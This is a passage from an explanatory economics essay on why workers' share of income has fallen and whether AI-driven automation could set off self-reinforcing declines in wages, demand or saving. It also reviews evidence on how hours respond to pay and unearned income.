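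Still, the timing is odd because, as the economist Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the share has been falling while unemployment is low, when workers could once push for a larger share. Consistent with that fall, the Bureau reports that profit per unit of output at companies outside finance rose by 18.7% over the year to the third quarter, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%.

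### Where the share has not fallen

Thirteen of the world's 16 largest economies have seen their labour share decline, according to Karabarbounis, including China, India, Japan, Germany and Mexico. It rose in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. The size of the typical fall depends on the starting date, partly because more countries have data for recent years:

| Period | Countries | Change in the median country |
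|---|---|---|
| 1970–2019 | 16 | −8.6 points |
| 1980–2019 | 27 | −6.7 points |
| 1995–2019 | 57 | −2.5 points |

Over the shortest period, the labour share rose in at least a quarter of the countries. This helps explain why Autor and Kausik found a slight increase in eleven rich countries outside the United States between 1995 and 2021, since a study that starts in 1995 misses much of the earlier decline.

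International organisations, using their own methods, also find a decline. The OECD's 2012 *Employment Outlook* reported that the median labour share among its members fell from 66.1% in the early 1990s to 61.7% in the late 2000s. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that workers' share of world income had fallen from 53.9% to 52.3% over twenty years. Estimates for poorer countries are especially uncertain because so many people there work for themselves. The OECD paper *Accounting for the self employed in labour share estimates* questions the usual assumption that the self-employed earn as much as the average employee, and tests an alternative for the United States that matches them to employees of the same sex and age group.

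The labour share has fallen in countries as different as India and the United States, and Karabarbounis argues that this is unlikely to have happened for unrelated reasons. An explanation that depends on one country's tax code or housing market can therefore account for at most part of the decline. He favours technology as the common cause but acknowledges that many economists disagree. He is not neutral, since he helped develop one of the main technological theories.

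### Automation or cheaper machines?

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains the labour share by the balance between two effects. Automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while new tasks, such as programming or operating the machines, increase demand for them. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced demand for American labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the share stayed roughly stable. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%.

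The large falls in manufacturing fit this account well, but Acemoglu and Restrepo do not observe most of the tasks. They take the change in an industry's labour share, subtract what wages and the cost of capital can explain, and count a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as new tasks. If an industry's firms used market power to raise their prices, the resulting fall in its labour share would look like automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the measure moves with direct signs of automation, such as the use of robots, which makes it more credible but doesn't remove the problem.

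Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman proposed a simpler theory in 2014, that machines became cheap and firms bought them instead of hiring people. They found that the price of investment goods had fallen by about 25% relative to consumer goods since 1975, and that labour shares had fallen more in countries where the price fell more. In their model, capital's share of costs is proportional to:

(cost of capital)^(1 − σ)

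Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and its cost falls by a quarter. With Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, of about 1.25, capital's share rises to 37.6%. That rise of 2.6 percentage points is roughly half of the fall in the labour share that they wanted to explain. With Autor and Kausik's US estimate of 0.92, capital's share would instead slip to 34.2%, because firms would not add enough machines to make up for the lower price. As most studies put σ below 1, cheaper machines on their own are a doubtful explanation for the fall in the labour share. Automation, by contrast, can lower the labour share whatever σ is.

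### Dominant firms and higher markups

An industry's labour share can fall even when the share in each firm stays the same. Suppose one supermarket chain pays 70% of its income to workers and a more efficient rival pays 50%. If the rival's part of the market grows from half to three-quarters, the industry's labour share drops from 60% to 55%. David Autor and four co-authors argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that this happened in the United States. They found that the labour share in a typical firm changed little and that most of the decline came from the growth of firms with low labour shares. The decline was also larger in industries where sales had become more concentrated.

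This is consistent with the New York Fed's result, because sales can move between firms without moving between industries. But it is hard to tell why the dominant firms became dominant. They may have won customers by automating earlier than their rivals, in which case the theory describes how automation lowers the labour share and is not an alternative explanation.

Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) attributes the fall in labour's share to markups, the gap between prices and costs. Barkai separates what firms must pay for the use of capital from the pure profit left over. If a firm has $1,000 of equipment and $100 of income after wages, and investors require a return of 10%, the firm makes no pure profit. If they require only 6%, $40 of the $100 is pure profit. Barkai found that, for American companies between 1984 and 2014, the cost of capital fell as a share of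 income by about as much as labour's share did, and pure profit's share rose to make up for both declines.

The result depends on the return investors require, which nobody can observe. Barkai infers it mainly from bond yields, which fell a great deal. If investors came to see business as riskier and demanded a larger premium over bonds, some of the apparent profit was an ordinary return on capital. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies jumped around the pandemic and remained high into 2026. That is consistent with higher markups, but automation also raises returns in Moll and colleagues' model. The distinction matters most to workers, because higher markups, unlike automation, bring no extra output that could keep wages growing.

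### Houses, software and owners' pay

Other explanations hold that much of the fall does not involve employers. Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that the long rise in capital's net share across seven large rich economies came from housing. As homes became more valuable, national accounts recorded more rent, including the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves. The finding was an effective reply to Piketty, who had described the rise as a general return of capital.

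Housing explains much less of the recent American decline. Karabarbounis estimates that from 1996 to 2022 the labour share fell by 1.8 percentage points a decade in the whole economy, by 2.0 points without housing and by 3.3 points in the corporate sector, which contains no housing. The Bureau's series also excludes owner-occupied homes, so they cannot explain its record low.

Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that the long decline in the US labour share disappears if software, research and similar products are not counted as investment, as US statisticians now count them. For example, a firm might have $100 of income, pay $70 in wages, including $10 to researchers, and leave its owners $30. Under the old rules, labour's share was 70%. Counting the research as a $10 investment raises the firm's output to $110 and the owners' income to $40, so labour's share falls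 to 64% even though wages are still $70.

Karabarbounis replies that the new rules are right because research produces returns in later years, and those returns belong to the firm's owners. On that view, the old accounts hid a real shift in ownership. The dispute is about whether to call spending on software and research an expense or an asset, which arithmetic cannot settle. Under the new rules, heavy spending of this kind can lower the measured labour share immediately, before the products have replaced any worker.

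American tax law gives business owners a reason to report their pay as profit. Many American firms are pass-throughs, which pay no corporate income tax because their owners pay personal tax on the profits instead. A dentist who owns such a practice can often save on payroll tax by taking a smaller salary and a larger profit, so part of her pay is counted as capital income. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records and attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 1978 to the growth of these firms. That leaves two-thirds of the fall unexplained, and an American tax incentive cannot explain why the share also fell in Japan and Mexico.

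These explanations overlap, so adding up the percentages from different studies would count some of the decline twice. A reasonable reading is that measurement accounts for a substantial minority of the American decline, and that technology, market power and the loss of worker power account for most of the rest. The effects of technology and market power are hard to separate.

### Is AI visible yet?

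Most of the fall in the labour share came before businesses had much AI to use. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restraint in hiring after firms overhired during the pandemic recovery. DiSalvo and York's figures support his timing, since the largest jump in capital's net share came in 2020 and 2021.

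Daco's argument applies better to the level of the share than to its latest movements. By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading technology firms, so it could have caused part of the one-point drop in two quarters. The national figures cannot separate that effect from those of strong profits, import duties or chance.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI is already lowering demand for labour, by drawing investment away from industries that employ more people rather than by replacing workers. *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman 2026) gives the example of a data centre that costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers. Krugman expects data centres to absorb over $10 trillion by 2032, and calculates that they will employ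 roughly ten million fewer people than the same investment would have in other industries. He expects those people to find other work, but at lower wages than they would otherwise have earned.

The argument holds only if the money spent on data centres would otherwise have gone into other American investment, but some of it might have gone to shareholders or come from abroad. The effect on jobs also depends on which investment disappears. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman names housing and manufacturing as the main losers. A factory would have provided permanent jobs, but a finished house employs hardly anyone, so building fewer houses mostly reduces construction work, which data centres also provide. The ten million figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

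Few studies measure AI's effect on the labour share directly. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) used data going back to 2000 and found that when a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5% to 1.6%, or less than one percentage point. Most of the inventions in the data came before today's AI systems, and the region that invents a technology may not be the one that uses it.

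More research looks at jobs, but the results conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Both could be right, because losses among beginners can be too small to show up in an average over all workers. But both used data from before 2026, when AI agents became far more capable.

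In November 2026, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, with signs of substitution for younger workers in some sectors (Reuters, 2026). Layoff counts also suggest little displacement. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too high if firms blame AI for cuts because it sounds better than poor sales, or too low because it misses firms that don't replace people who leave.

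The job market weakened late in the year. Prior (2026), in *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low*, reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that revisions cut 78,000 jobs from the totals for the previous two months. Unemployment still slipped to 4.0%. Transport, warehousing, retail and wholesale trade lost jobs while health care gained them, which is not what one would expect if AI were mainly replacing people who work at computers.

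### Pay, hours and effort

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, and on one measure this happened recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 0.7%. If the prices firms charged rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share would have fallen by about 1.7%, or 0.9 percentage points, and owners would have gained much more than workers.

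Other figures are less favourable. Daco described pay in the second quarter as flat or slightly falling in real terms, and Prior reports that average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year to November, less than inflation. The Bureau's broader measure includes benefits and bonuses, which average hourly earnings mostly leave out. It is therefore unclear whether the typical worker's pay is rising, and the labour share does not show this because it combines everyone's pay. Baker argues that most of the typical worker's lost share went to highly paid employees, not to capital.

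A lower labour share is also not a sign that people are putting in less effort. Total hours worked in nonfarm business have grown by 0.4% a year since the end of 2019. If people worked less, labour would become scarcer and its share would probably rise. In the earlier worked example, with σ at 0.5, half the tasks automated and 3 units of capital, labour receives 75% of income. If people worked a fifth less, its share would rise to 79%.

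The participation rate, the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one, comes closer to measuring whether people are giving up on work. It slipped to 61.8% in November. But it also falls when people retire or stay in education. To learn whether weaker rewards are the reason, economists have to track how individuals respond when their pay or other income changes.

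## Does the process feed itself or correct itself?

A fall in pay can happen once, or it can make people act in ways that push pay down again. The decline becomes a runaway spiral only if each fall is larger than the one before.

Suppose automation lowers the average wage by $10 and people's response lowers it further. If each cut is half the size of the one before, the wage falls by $20 in total. If each is 1.2 times the size of the one before, the wage keeps falling until something outside the process stops it. Economists have modelled several ways one cut could lead to the next, through what workers save, how long they work or what they buy.

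### Young workers who save less

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy in which everyone lives for two periods. Young people have no skills or property and work full time for a wage. They spend half of it and put the rest into training and machines. In old age they earn a return on both and spend everything. Machines can replace the young but not the skilled, so better machines lower young people's wages. The young then save less, and the next generation starts work in an economy with fewer machines and less skill. In their example, output is:

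Y = 10 × (L + uM)^0.6 × S^0.4

Here L is the number of young workers, fixed at 1, M is the number of machines, S is the amount of skill, and u is how many workers each machine can replace. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results match 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines suddenly improve, and u rises from 1 to 10:

| Generation | Wage when young | Spending when young | Spending when old | Lifetime well-being |
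|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5.10 | 2.55 | 13.0 | 5.76 |
| Old when machines improve | 5.10 | 2.55 | 49.3 | 11.22 |
| Young when machines improve | 2.53 | 1.27 | 25.7 | 5.70 |
| All later generations | 2.03 | 1.02 | 20.6 | 4.58 |

The generation that already owns machines and skills gets a windfall, and every later generation is worse off. Well-being here is the square root of the product of spending in youth and spending in old age, so being very poor when young lowers it a lot, even if a rich old age follows.

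This loop fades quickly. The wage halves, falls by another fifth and then stops falling. The second fall happens because people buy more machines and less training until both yield the same return. In this formula, that balance sets the wage however much people save, so lower saving does not cause the fall. Lower saving does shrink the economy. Output jumps from 18.1 to 51.9 when machines improve, then drops to 22.7 as the stock of machines and skills runs down, which is still a quarter more than at the start.

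The harm comes from how income is divided between generations, so Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government tax some of the windfall. In their example, it takes 0.25 of the old generation's 1.13 machines, keeps them running and pays most of the earnings to the young. Every generation then gains, including the one taxed.

They cite American incomes as evidence that age matters. Men aged 45–54 had a median income 4% above that of men aged 25–34 in 1950, 11% above in 1970 and 41% above in 2011. The trend fits the model but could have other causes, and among women the gap narrowed slightly after 1970.

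In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) model an economy in which pay rises before it falls. Some workers write software, which firms combine with machines to make goods. Others provide personal services. At first, software lasts for only one period of 30 to 40 years. Then an invention allows 70% of it to survive into the next period. Durable software is worth more, so programmers' pay rises. But old software accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with software written by earlier generations. Many move into services, which lowers prices and pay there.

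The long-run result depends heavily on how much young people save:

| Long-run change | Young save 20% of income | Young save 85% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, after inflation | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| National income | −4.2% | +16.8% |

In the low-saving case, the economy booms for the first few decades but ends up with 65% fewer machines, and the labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. People who are young when the invention arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2% of their lifetime resources, while those born much later lose 16.5%.

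Large improvements in automation may do less harm than small ones. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find cases in which a small rise in robot productivity leaves later generations worse off but a large rise leaves them better off. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about junior jobs. When machines do the work that beginners used to learn from, people earn less early in their careers and wait longer for the reward. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, and the economy later runs short of experienced workers. Asriyan and colleagues find that long-run output falls if the machines are barely cheaper than the beginners but rises if automation is productive enough.

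The savings loop depends on who provides the money for investment. In these models that money comes from wages, because owners are old people who spend everything before they die. Benzell and colleagues say the harm would disappear if families planned across generations, because higher interest rates would then lead them to save more. They cite strong evidence that most families don't plan this way. But a few rich families planning this way could be enough, because they own so much of the wealth.

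The savings loop is therefore hard to reconcile with the fear that owners will reinvest until they own nearly everything. An economy whose owners save that much is not short of capital. More saving would not necessarily help workers, either. In Acemoglu's (2025) model, firms choose what kind of technology to develop, and a higher saving rate can lower wages at first and slow their later growth, although wages still rise in the long run.

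### Longer hours that lower pay

In the savings models, nobody chooses how long to work. Bond and Kremens, who also estimated the threshold for capital dominance, make that choice central in a draft from March 2026. Households in their model differ only in how well they hold capital, and this difference splits them into capitalists, who own the capital, and workers, who live on wages.

A pay cut can lead people with no other income to work longer. If they all do so, labour becomes more plentiful and pay falls again. Whether this process fades depends partly on σ, which determines how sharply extra labour lowers the wage, and partly on ε, the elasticity that measures how easily people trade consumption for leisure. When ε is low, people give up a lot of free time to protect their spending.

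If machines earn nearly all income, 1% more hours lowers the wage by about 1/σ percent. A wage that is 1% lower then makes people work up to (1 − ε) percent longer. Each round therefore multiplies the change in hours by as much as:

(1 − ε) / σ

This is greater than 1 when σ + ε is less than 1, which is Bond and Kremens's condition for two possible long-run outcomes. With σ at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, a 1% increase in hours lowers the wage by 2%, which raises hours by another 1.6%, so the process grows. With ε at 0.7, the second increase is only 0.6%, so the process dies out.

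An invented example shows how the same economy can have two different outcomes. Suppose every worker wants to earn $600 a week and can work at most 60 hours. With σ at 0.5, doubling everyone's hours cuts the hourly wage to a quarter of what it was. The wage can't go above $40 an hour, because at that point human work is so scarce that it limits all production.

| Hours everyone works | Wage employers pay | Hours people then want |
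|---|---|---|
| 15 | $40.00 | 15 |
| 25 | $28.80 | 21 |
| 30 | $20.00 | 30 |
| 40 | $11.25 | 53 |
| 60 | $5.00 | 60 (the limit) |

If workers start at 25 hours, they earn more than the $600 they need and cut back, which raises the wage and lets them cut back again. They end up working 15 hours at $40 an hour. If they start at 40 hours, they earn less than $600 and work more, which lowers the wage. They end up working 60 hours at $5 an hour and earning only $300. No worker can fix this alone, because one person's shorter hours don't change the wage.

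The bad outcome is the opposite of a collapse in effort. People work as much as they can because work pays so badly.

Bond and Kremens find that two outcomes are possible only when automation proceeds at a moderate pace. If it is slow, labour stays scarce enough for wages to keep growing even if people work long hours. If it is fast, machines take over so many tasks that working shorter hours can't keep wages growing.

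A government can remove the bad outcome by promising to top up low wages. Suppose it guarantees $30 an hour in the example. People then need only 20 hours to earn $600, and once they all work 20 hours, employers have to pay $40. The top-up would cost $1,500 a week per worker at 60 hours, $750 at 40 hours, $30 at 25 hours and nothing at 20. Deposit insurance works similarly, because savers who trust the promise have no reason to start a run on the bank. The top-up would cost more if people cut their hours slowly, or if employers with little competition lowered their wages and left the government to pay the difference.

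The condition on the elasticities is hard to meet. With Autor and Kausik's estimates of σ, ε would have to be below 0.08 in the United States and below 0.28 in the other rich countries they studied. For the United States, this means workers would have to make up nearly all of any pay cut by working longer. The trap is more plausible in an economy where σ is around 0.5, the value Bond and Kremens use.

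### Layoffs that remove customers

In Ford's loop, spending falls because workers who lose their wages stop buying what firms sell. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas explain why firms might cause this damage even when they all foresee it.

In an illustrative example, a worker costs 100 and an AI system that does the same job costs 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them. Each automated job therefore reduces workers' income by 70 and the industry's sales by 35.

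Converting the easiest jobs to AI costs almost nothing, and the cost rises steadily to 100 for the hardest. Each conversion saves a firm 70 but reduces sales across all firms by 35, so firms acting together would stop when converting another job cost 35. A firm with nine equal rivals bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 3.5, so it keeps converting jobs until the cost reaches 66.5.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Owners' gain per original job |
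|---|---|---|
| One, or several acting together | 35% | 6.1 |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, competition has eliminated the owners' entire gain. An agreement to limit automation would fail, because each firm earns more by automating, no matter what the others do. Better AI makes the problem worse. When AI produces more than a worker does, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating, but they all do the same, so their gains cancel out.

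Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare policies. A basic income raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't either, since the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Profit-sharing helps only slightly. With ten firms, even giving workers all the profits would lower automation from 66.5% to 63.6%, because workers would spend only half of that money in the industry. Retraining helps more. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their pay, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 9.

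Only a tax on each automated job closes the gap completely. With ten firms, the tax would be 31.5, equal to the sales that the other nine lose for each job automated. If the government spent the revenue on retraining, displaced workers would recover more of their pay and the tax could fall over time. Firms might respond to the tax by moving the work abroad, so countries would need to coordinate.

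Such a tax would be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI worker's "pay" is hard to define. A tax on firms' purchases of AI services would encourage them to build their own systems, so the paper suggests adding a tax on data centres. It also notes that payroll taxes already reward employers for replacing people, which gives governments a reason to change the tax system even if the demand problem is small.

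These policy results depend on money leaving the industry when income moves from workers to owners. That is reasonable for one industry, but across the whole economy, what owners spend on yachts or data centres becomes somebody else's sales, and other people can borrow and spend what owners put in a bank. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. This is the standard reply to the fear that automation will destroy demand, and it is a strong one as long as interest rates have room to fall. But the new spending may not employ the people who lost their jobs.

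Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would make the problem larger, because people who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. But such a model would also include owners' spending in every industry. Their own model has only one period, and its lower sales don't cause further layoffs. It shows how firms could automate too much, but it does not produce Ford's downward spiral.

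Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, explains why spending by the rich might be a poor substitute for middle-class spending. In his model, people buy necessities first and add luxuries as they get richer. Mass production needs skilled staff, so it is profitable only for products with many buyers. When AI replaces the skilled staff, producers of luxuries lose the customers who made mass production profitable. A few very rich owners can't replace those customers, as in Ford's example of the phone salesman.

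Suppose each product sells for 10 and costs 5 to mass-produce. Skilled workers who earned 150 could buy 15 products. After AI makes their skills worthless, everyone earns 100 and buys only the first ten. A one-third tax on profits, shared out equally, would raise incomes to 120, so they would buy the next two products too. The maker of the twelfth product would then keep 3.33 per customer after tax instead of earning nothing, while the maker of the first would keep 3.33 instead of 5.

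Owners therefore disagree about policy. Saint-Paul expects a luxury producer that controls the government to choose AI with a basic income, or to restrict AI if the state cannot collect enough tax to make everyone a customer. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, producers of necessities outbid the others and block redistribution. People in his model keep doing unskilled work, but they stop acquiring skills that no longer pay.

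### New work, cheaper goods and shorter hours

Displaced workers can move into work that did not exist before. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* cites farming, which employed 80–90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today. Workers no longer needed on farms moved into other jobs.

This process can correct itself if it responds to wages. Benzell and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which firms automate more when wages are high and create more new work for people when wages are low. When pay falls, firms look for things that cheap labour could do. This correction fails if AI can do the new tasks as soon as anyone invents them. It can also be slow. Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, even though the wider economy recovered.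 If displaced workers instead moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand. Each firm would ignore part of the benefit to its rivals, so firms would automate too little.

Cheaper goods help people whose pay has not risen, and can also create work. Suppose a family spends $500 a week on manufactured goods and $500 on services such as childcare and haircuts. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 60%, the family can buy the same amount and save $300. If it spends half of that on services, its demand for human work rises by 30%.

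Not all families would spend the savings that way. Benzell and colleagues usually assume that people spend a fixed fraction of their budgets on services. As workers crowd into services in the low-saving case, output there rises by 27.4% but prices fall by 43.4%, so total earnings from services drop. In another case, people move half of their service spending to machine-made goods, and national income ends up 30.3% lower, although it would have risen if spending habits had stayed the same. Cheaper goods therefore help workers most when people spend the savings on other people's work, which new machine-made products make less likely.

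Automation also raises the return on capital. Saint-Paul gives the usual argument that this attracts more investment, which eventually raises wages. As in the earlier worked example, the argument holds only while some tasks still need people.

Shorter hours can raise wages by making labour scarce. In Bond and Kremens's good outcome, people use part of their higher pay to work less, and so keep their bargaining position. But Benzell and colleagues warn in *Robots Are Us* that policies which restrict the supply of labour would backfire. The disagreement comes mainly from how much wages rise when people work less. In the invented example, cutting everyone's week from 60 hours to 30 doubles weekly earnings from $300 to $600. In *Robots Are Us*, scarcer service workers charge higher prices but earn no more in total, because their customers spend a fixed share of income on them. Working less then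 brings in no extra money to save, and free time has no value in the model.

### What each loop would look like in the data

A demand trap should show up as falling profits. Ordinary models predict that cheaper production raises profits, so Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for mass layoffs and falling profits at the same time. The problem should be worst in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, so they suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. American data for 2026 are so far evidence against a demand trap, since profit per unit of output has risen and firms have blamed few layoffs on AI.

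If the savings loop were at work, investment would fall while the return on capital rose. High returns alone wouldn't show that the loop is at work, because automation raises them in almost any model. In the harmful case in *Robots Are Us*, the stock of machines starts to shrink immediately, even while wages are still booming. The rush to build data centres is hard to reconcile with this pattern, unless it displaces more investment elsewhere than it adds.

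The labour-supply trap would show up differently, as falling hourly pay and longer hours among people who live on wages, whether in one job or two. The American averages show no clear sign of this, but they could hide a trap among low-paid workers. A proper test would follow the hours of people whose own pay had fallen and who had little other income. If they worked less, Bond and Kremens's loop would run in reverse, and scarcer labour would help wages recover.

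Researchers would need to track displaced workers' earnings for several years to see whether new work is correcting the process. A low unemployment rate is not enough evidence, because a laid-off programmer who now delivers parcels for half her old pay counts as employed. If most displaced workers regained their former earnings, they could spend and save as before, which would weaken both the demand loop and the savings loop.

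## Do people work less when wages fall or income comes without work?

Suppose a person has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure. Her satisfaction is ln(consumption) + ln(leisure), a form economists call log utility, in which a 10% increase in either one is worth the same to her however much of it she already has. She earns w an hour and receives N a week without working. The hours that suit her best are:

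hours = 50 − N / (2w)

| Hourly wage | Hours with no other income | Hours with 400 a week of other income |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 |

In this example, a worker with no other income works 50 hours a week at any wage, because the substitution and income effects of a pay cut cancel exactly. They no longer cancel if she also receives 400 a week from another source. That money equals 20 hours' pay when her wage is 20 an hour and 100 hours' pay when it is 4, so her job matters less to her with each pay cut. Low pay can therefore lead people with other income to stop working, even if it would not do so alone.

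The example relies on an assumption about how people feel about leisure. Economists have studied how people actually respond by looking at changes in pay over a century and at cases where people suddenly received money they had not earned.

### A century of rising pay

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would work about 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about incomes, but a full-time job in a rich country still usually takes 35 to 40 hours a week.

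Keynes was right that working hours would fall. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020) that hours have fallen by a little less than half a percent a year across countries over the long run. At 0.4% a year, a 48-hour week in 1930 would have shrunk to about 33 hours by now. Reaching the 15 hours Keynes predicted for 2030 would have required a decline of about 1.2% a year. Hours in the United States have not followed this decline since the Second World War, partly because women took jobs while men cut back.

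*How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos, 2018) found a similar pattern across countries, with adults in poor countries working roughly 50% more hours than adults in rich ones. Within most countries, badly paid workers also work longer hours than well-paid ones, although in the richest countries this pattern disappears or reverses.

When pay rises permanently, the income effect seems to be slightly stronger than the substitution effect. If hours fall by 0.4% for every 2% increase in pay, and the same relationship holds when pay falls, halving everyone's pay would make them work about 15% more. That is closer to the overwork outcome in Bond and Kremens's model than to people giving up work. But nearly all the evidence comes from periods of rising pay. People with mortgages may respond differently to a fall, and countries that grew richer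 also introduced pensions and laws on working time, which may explain some of the drop in hours.

American men without a college education are the most difficult case for this view. Their real wages stagnated or fell for decades after the early 1970s, and more of them left the labour force. Among all American men aged 25 to 54, the share with a job or looking for one fell from about 97% in the mid-1950s to about 89% in recent years. In *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men*, Ariel Binder and John Bound (2019) doubt that lower pay alone explains this. They also point out that it is hard to find new work after local employers close, and that fewer men have a family to support because marriage has declined. A man who lives with his parents or relies on a disability benefit is also closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one.

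### Lottery winners

People with a lot of unearned income differ from other people in many ways, so comparing the two groups reveals little about how the money affects how much they work. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who wins and how much.

The most careful European study is *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017). It used three Swedish lotteries and compared only players who had the same chance of winning a given prize. In one lottery, scratch-card winners drew a second ticket that set the size of their prize. The sample has 247,425 observations, and the researchers used tax and employment registers to follow nearly everyone for years.

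Cesarini and colleagues found that lottery winners' earnings fell immediately by about 1.1% of the prize per year and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced annual earnings by 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Most winners who cut back worked shorter hours, and they were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. Winners' spouses also cut back, but by less. The researchers estimate that a 20-year-old winner gives up lifetime earnings worth about 17% of the prize, and a 60-year-old about 4%.

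Their model also yields a near-zero estimate for the effect of a lasting wage change on hours, because two small effects nearly cancel, much as they do in the worked example.

Americans respond more strongly to lottery wins. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) studied 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery between 1999 and 2016. It compared winners' earnings with those of people who won in later years, and found that the average winner earned about $3,800 a year less, a drop of 11%.

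The median prize was modest, at about $44,000 after tax per adult in the household, or about $1,900 a year if spread over the rest of the winner's life. Golosov and colleagues calculate that each extra dollar of unearned income lowers a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also pays about 10 cents less tax, so it has about 60 cents more to spend.

The worked example happens to give the same figure. Multiplying hours by the wage gives earnings of 50w − N/2, so each dollar of other income reduces earnings by 50 cents. The average American winner is therefore about as sensitive to unearned income as the person in the table.

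Winners who stayed in work also looked for different things in a job. For every extra $10,000 a year, the chance of moving to an employer with lower average pay rose by about 2 percentage points, and the chance of moving to a better-paying one fell by about as much. Golosov and colleagues suggest that winners were giving up pay for more pleasant work. These job choices matter for effort, as hours do, because people who no longer need a raise may stop competing for one.

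### Three years of monthly cash

Lottery players might be unusual, and a lump-sum prize is not much like a basic income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes a closer comparison, one of the largest American trials of monthly payments. Starting in November 2020, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Everyone was between 21 and 40 at the start, with a low or moderate income. The $1,000 payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

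| Outcome | Effect of the payments |
|---|---|
| Recipient's hours of work | 1.3 fewer a week, from about 30 |
| Recipients with a job | 4.1 percentage points fewer |
| Recipient's income, without the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Household's income, without the payments | About $3,200 a year lower |

Households' other income fell by about 28 cents for each extra dollar they received. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did, so a study that followed only recipients would have missed about half of the reduction. The margin of error is wide, and the true reduction for a recipient could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.5 hours a week.

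Supporters of basic income hope that people will use the free time to train, start a business or hold out for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues looked hard for such effects but found that recipients spent their extra time mainly on leisure. The quality of their jobs did not improve on any of six broad measures, and they did not start significantly more businesses, though they became more interested in doing so. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, but the difference could be due to chance.

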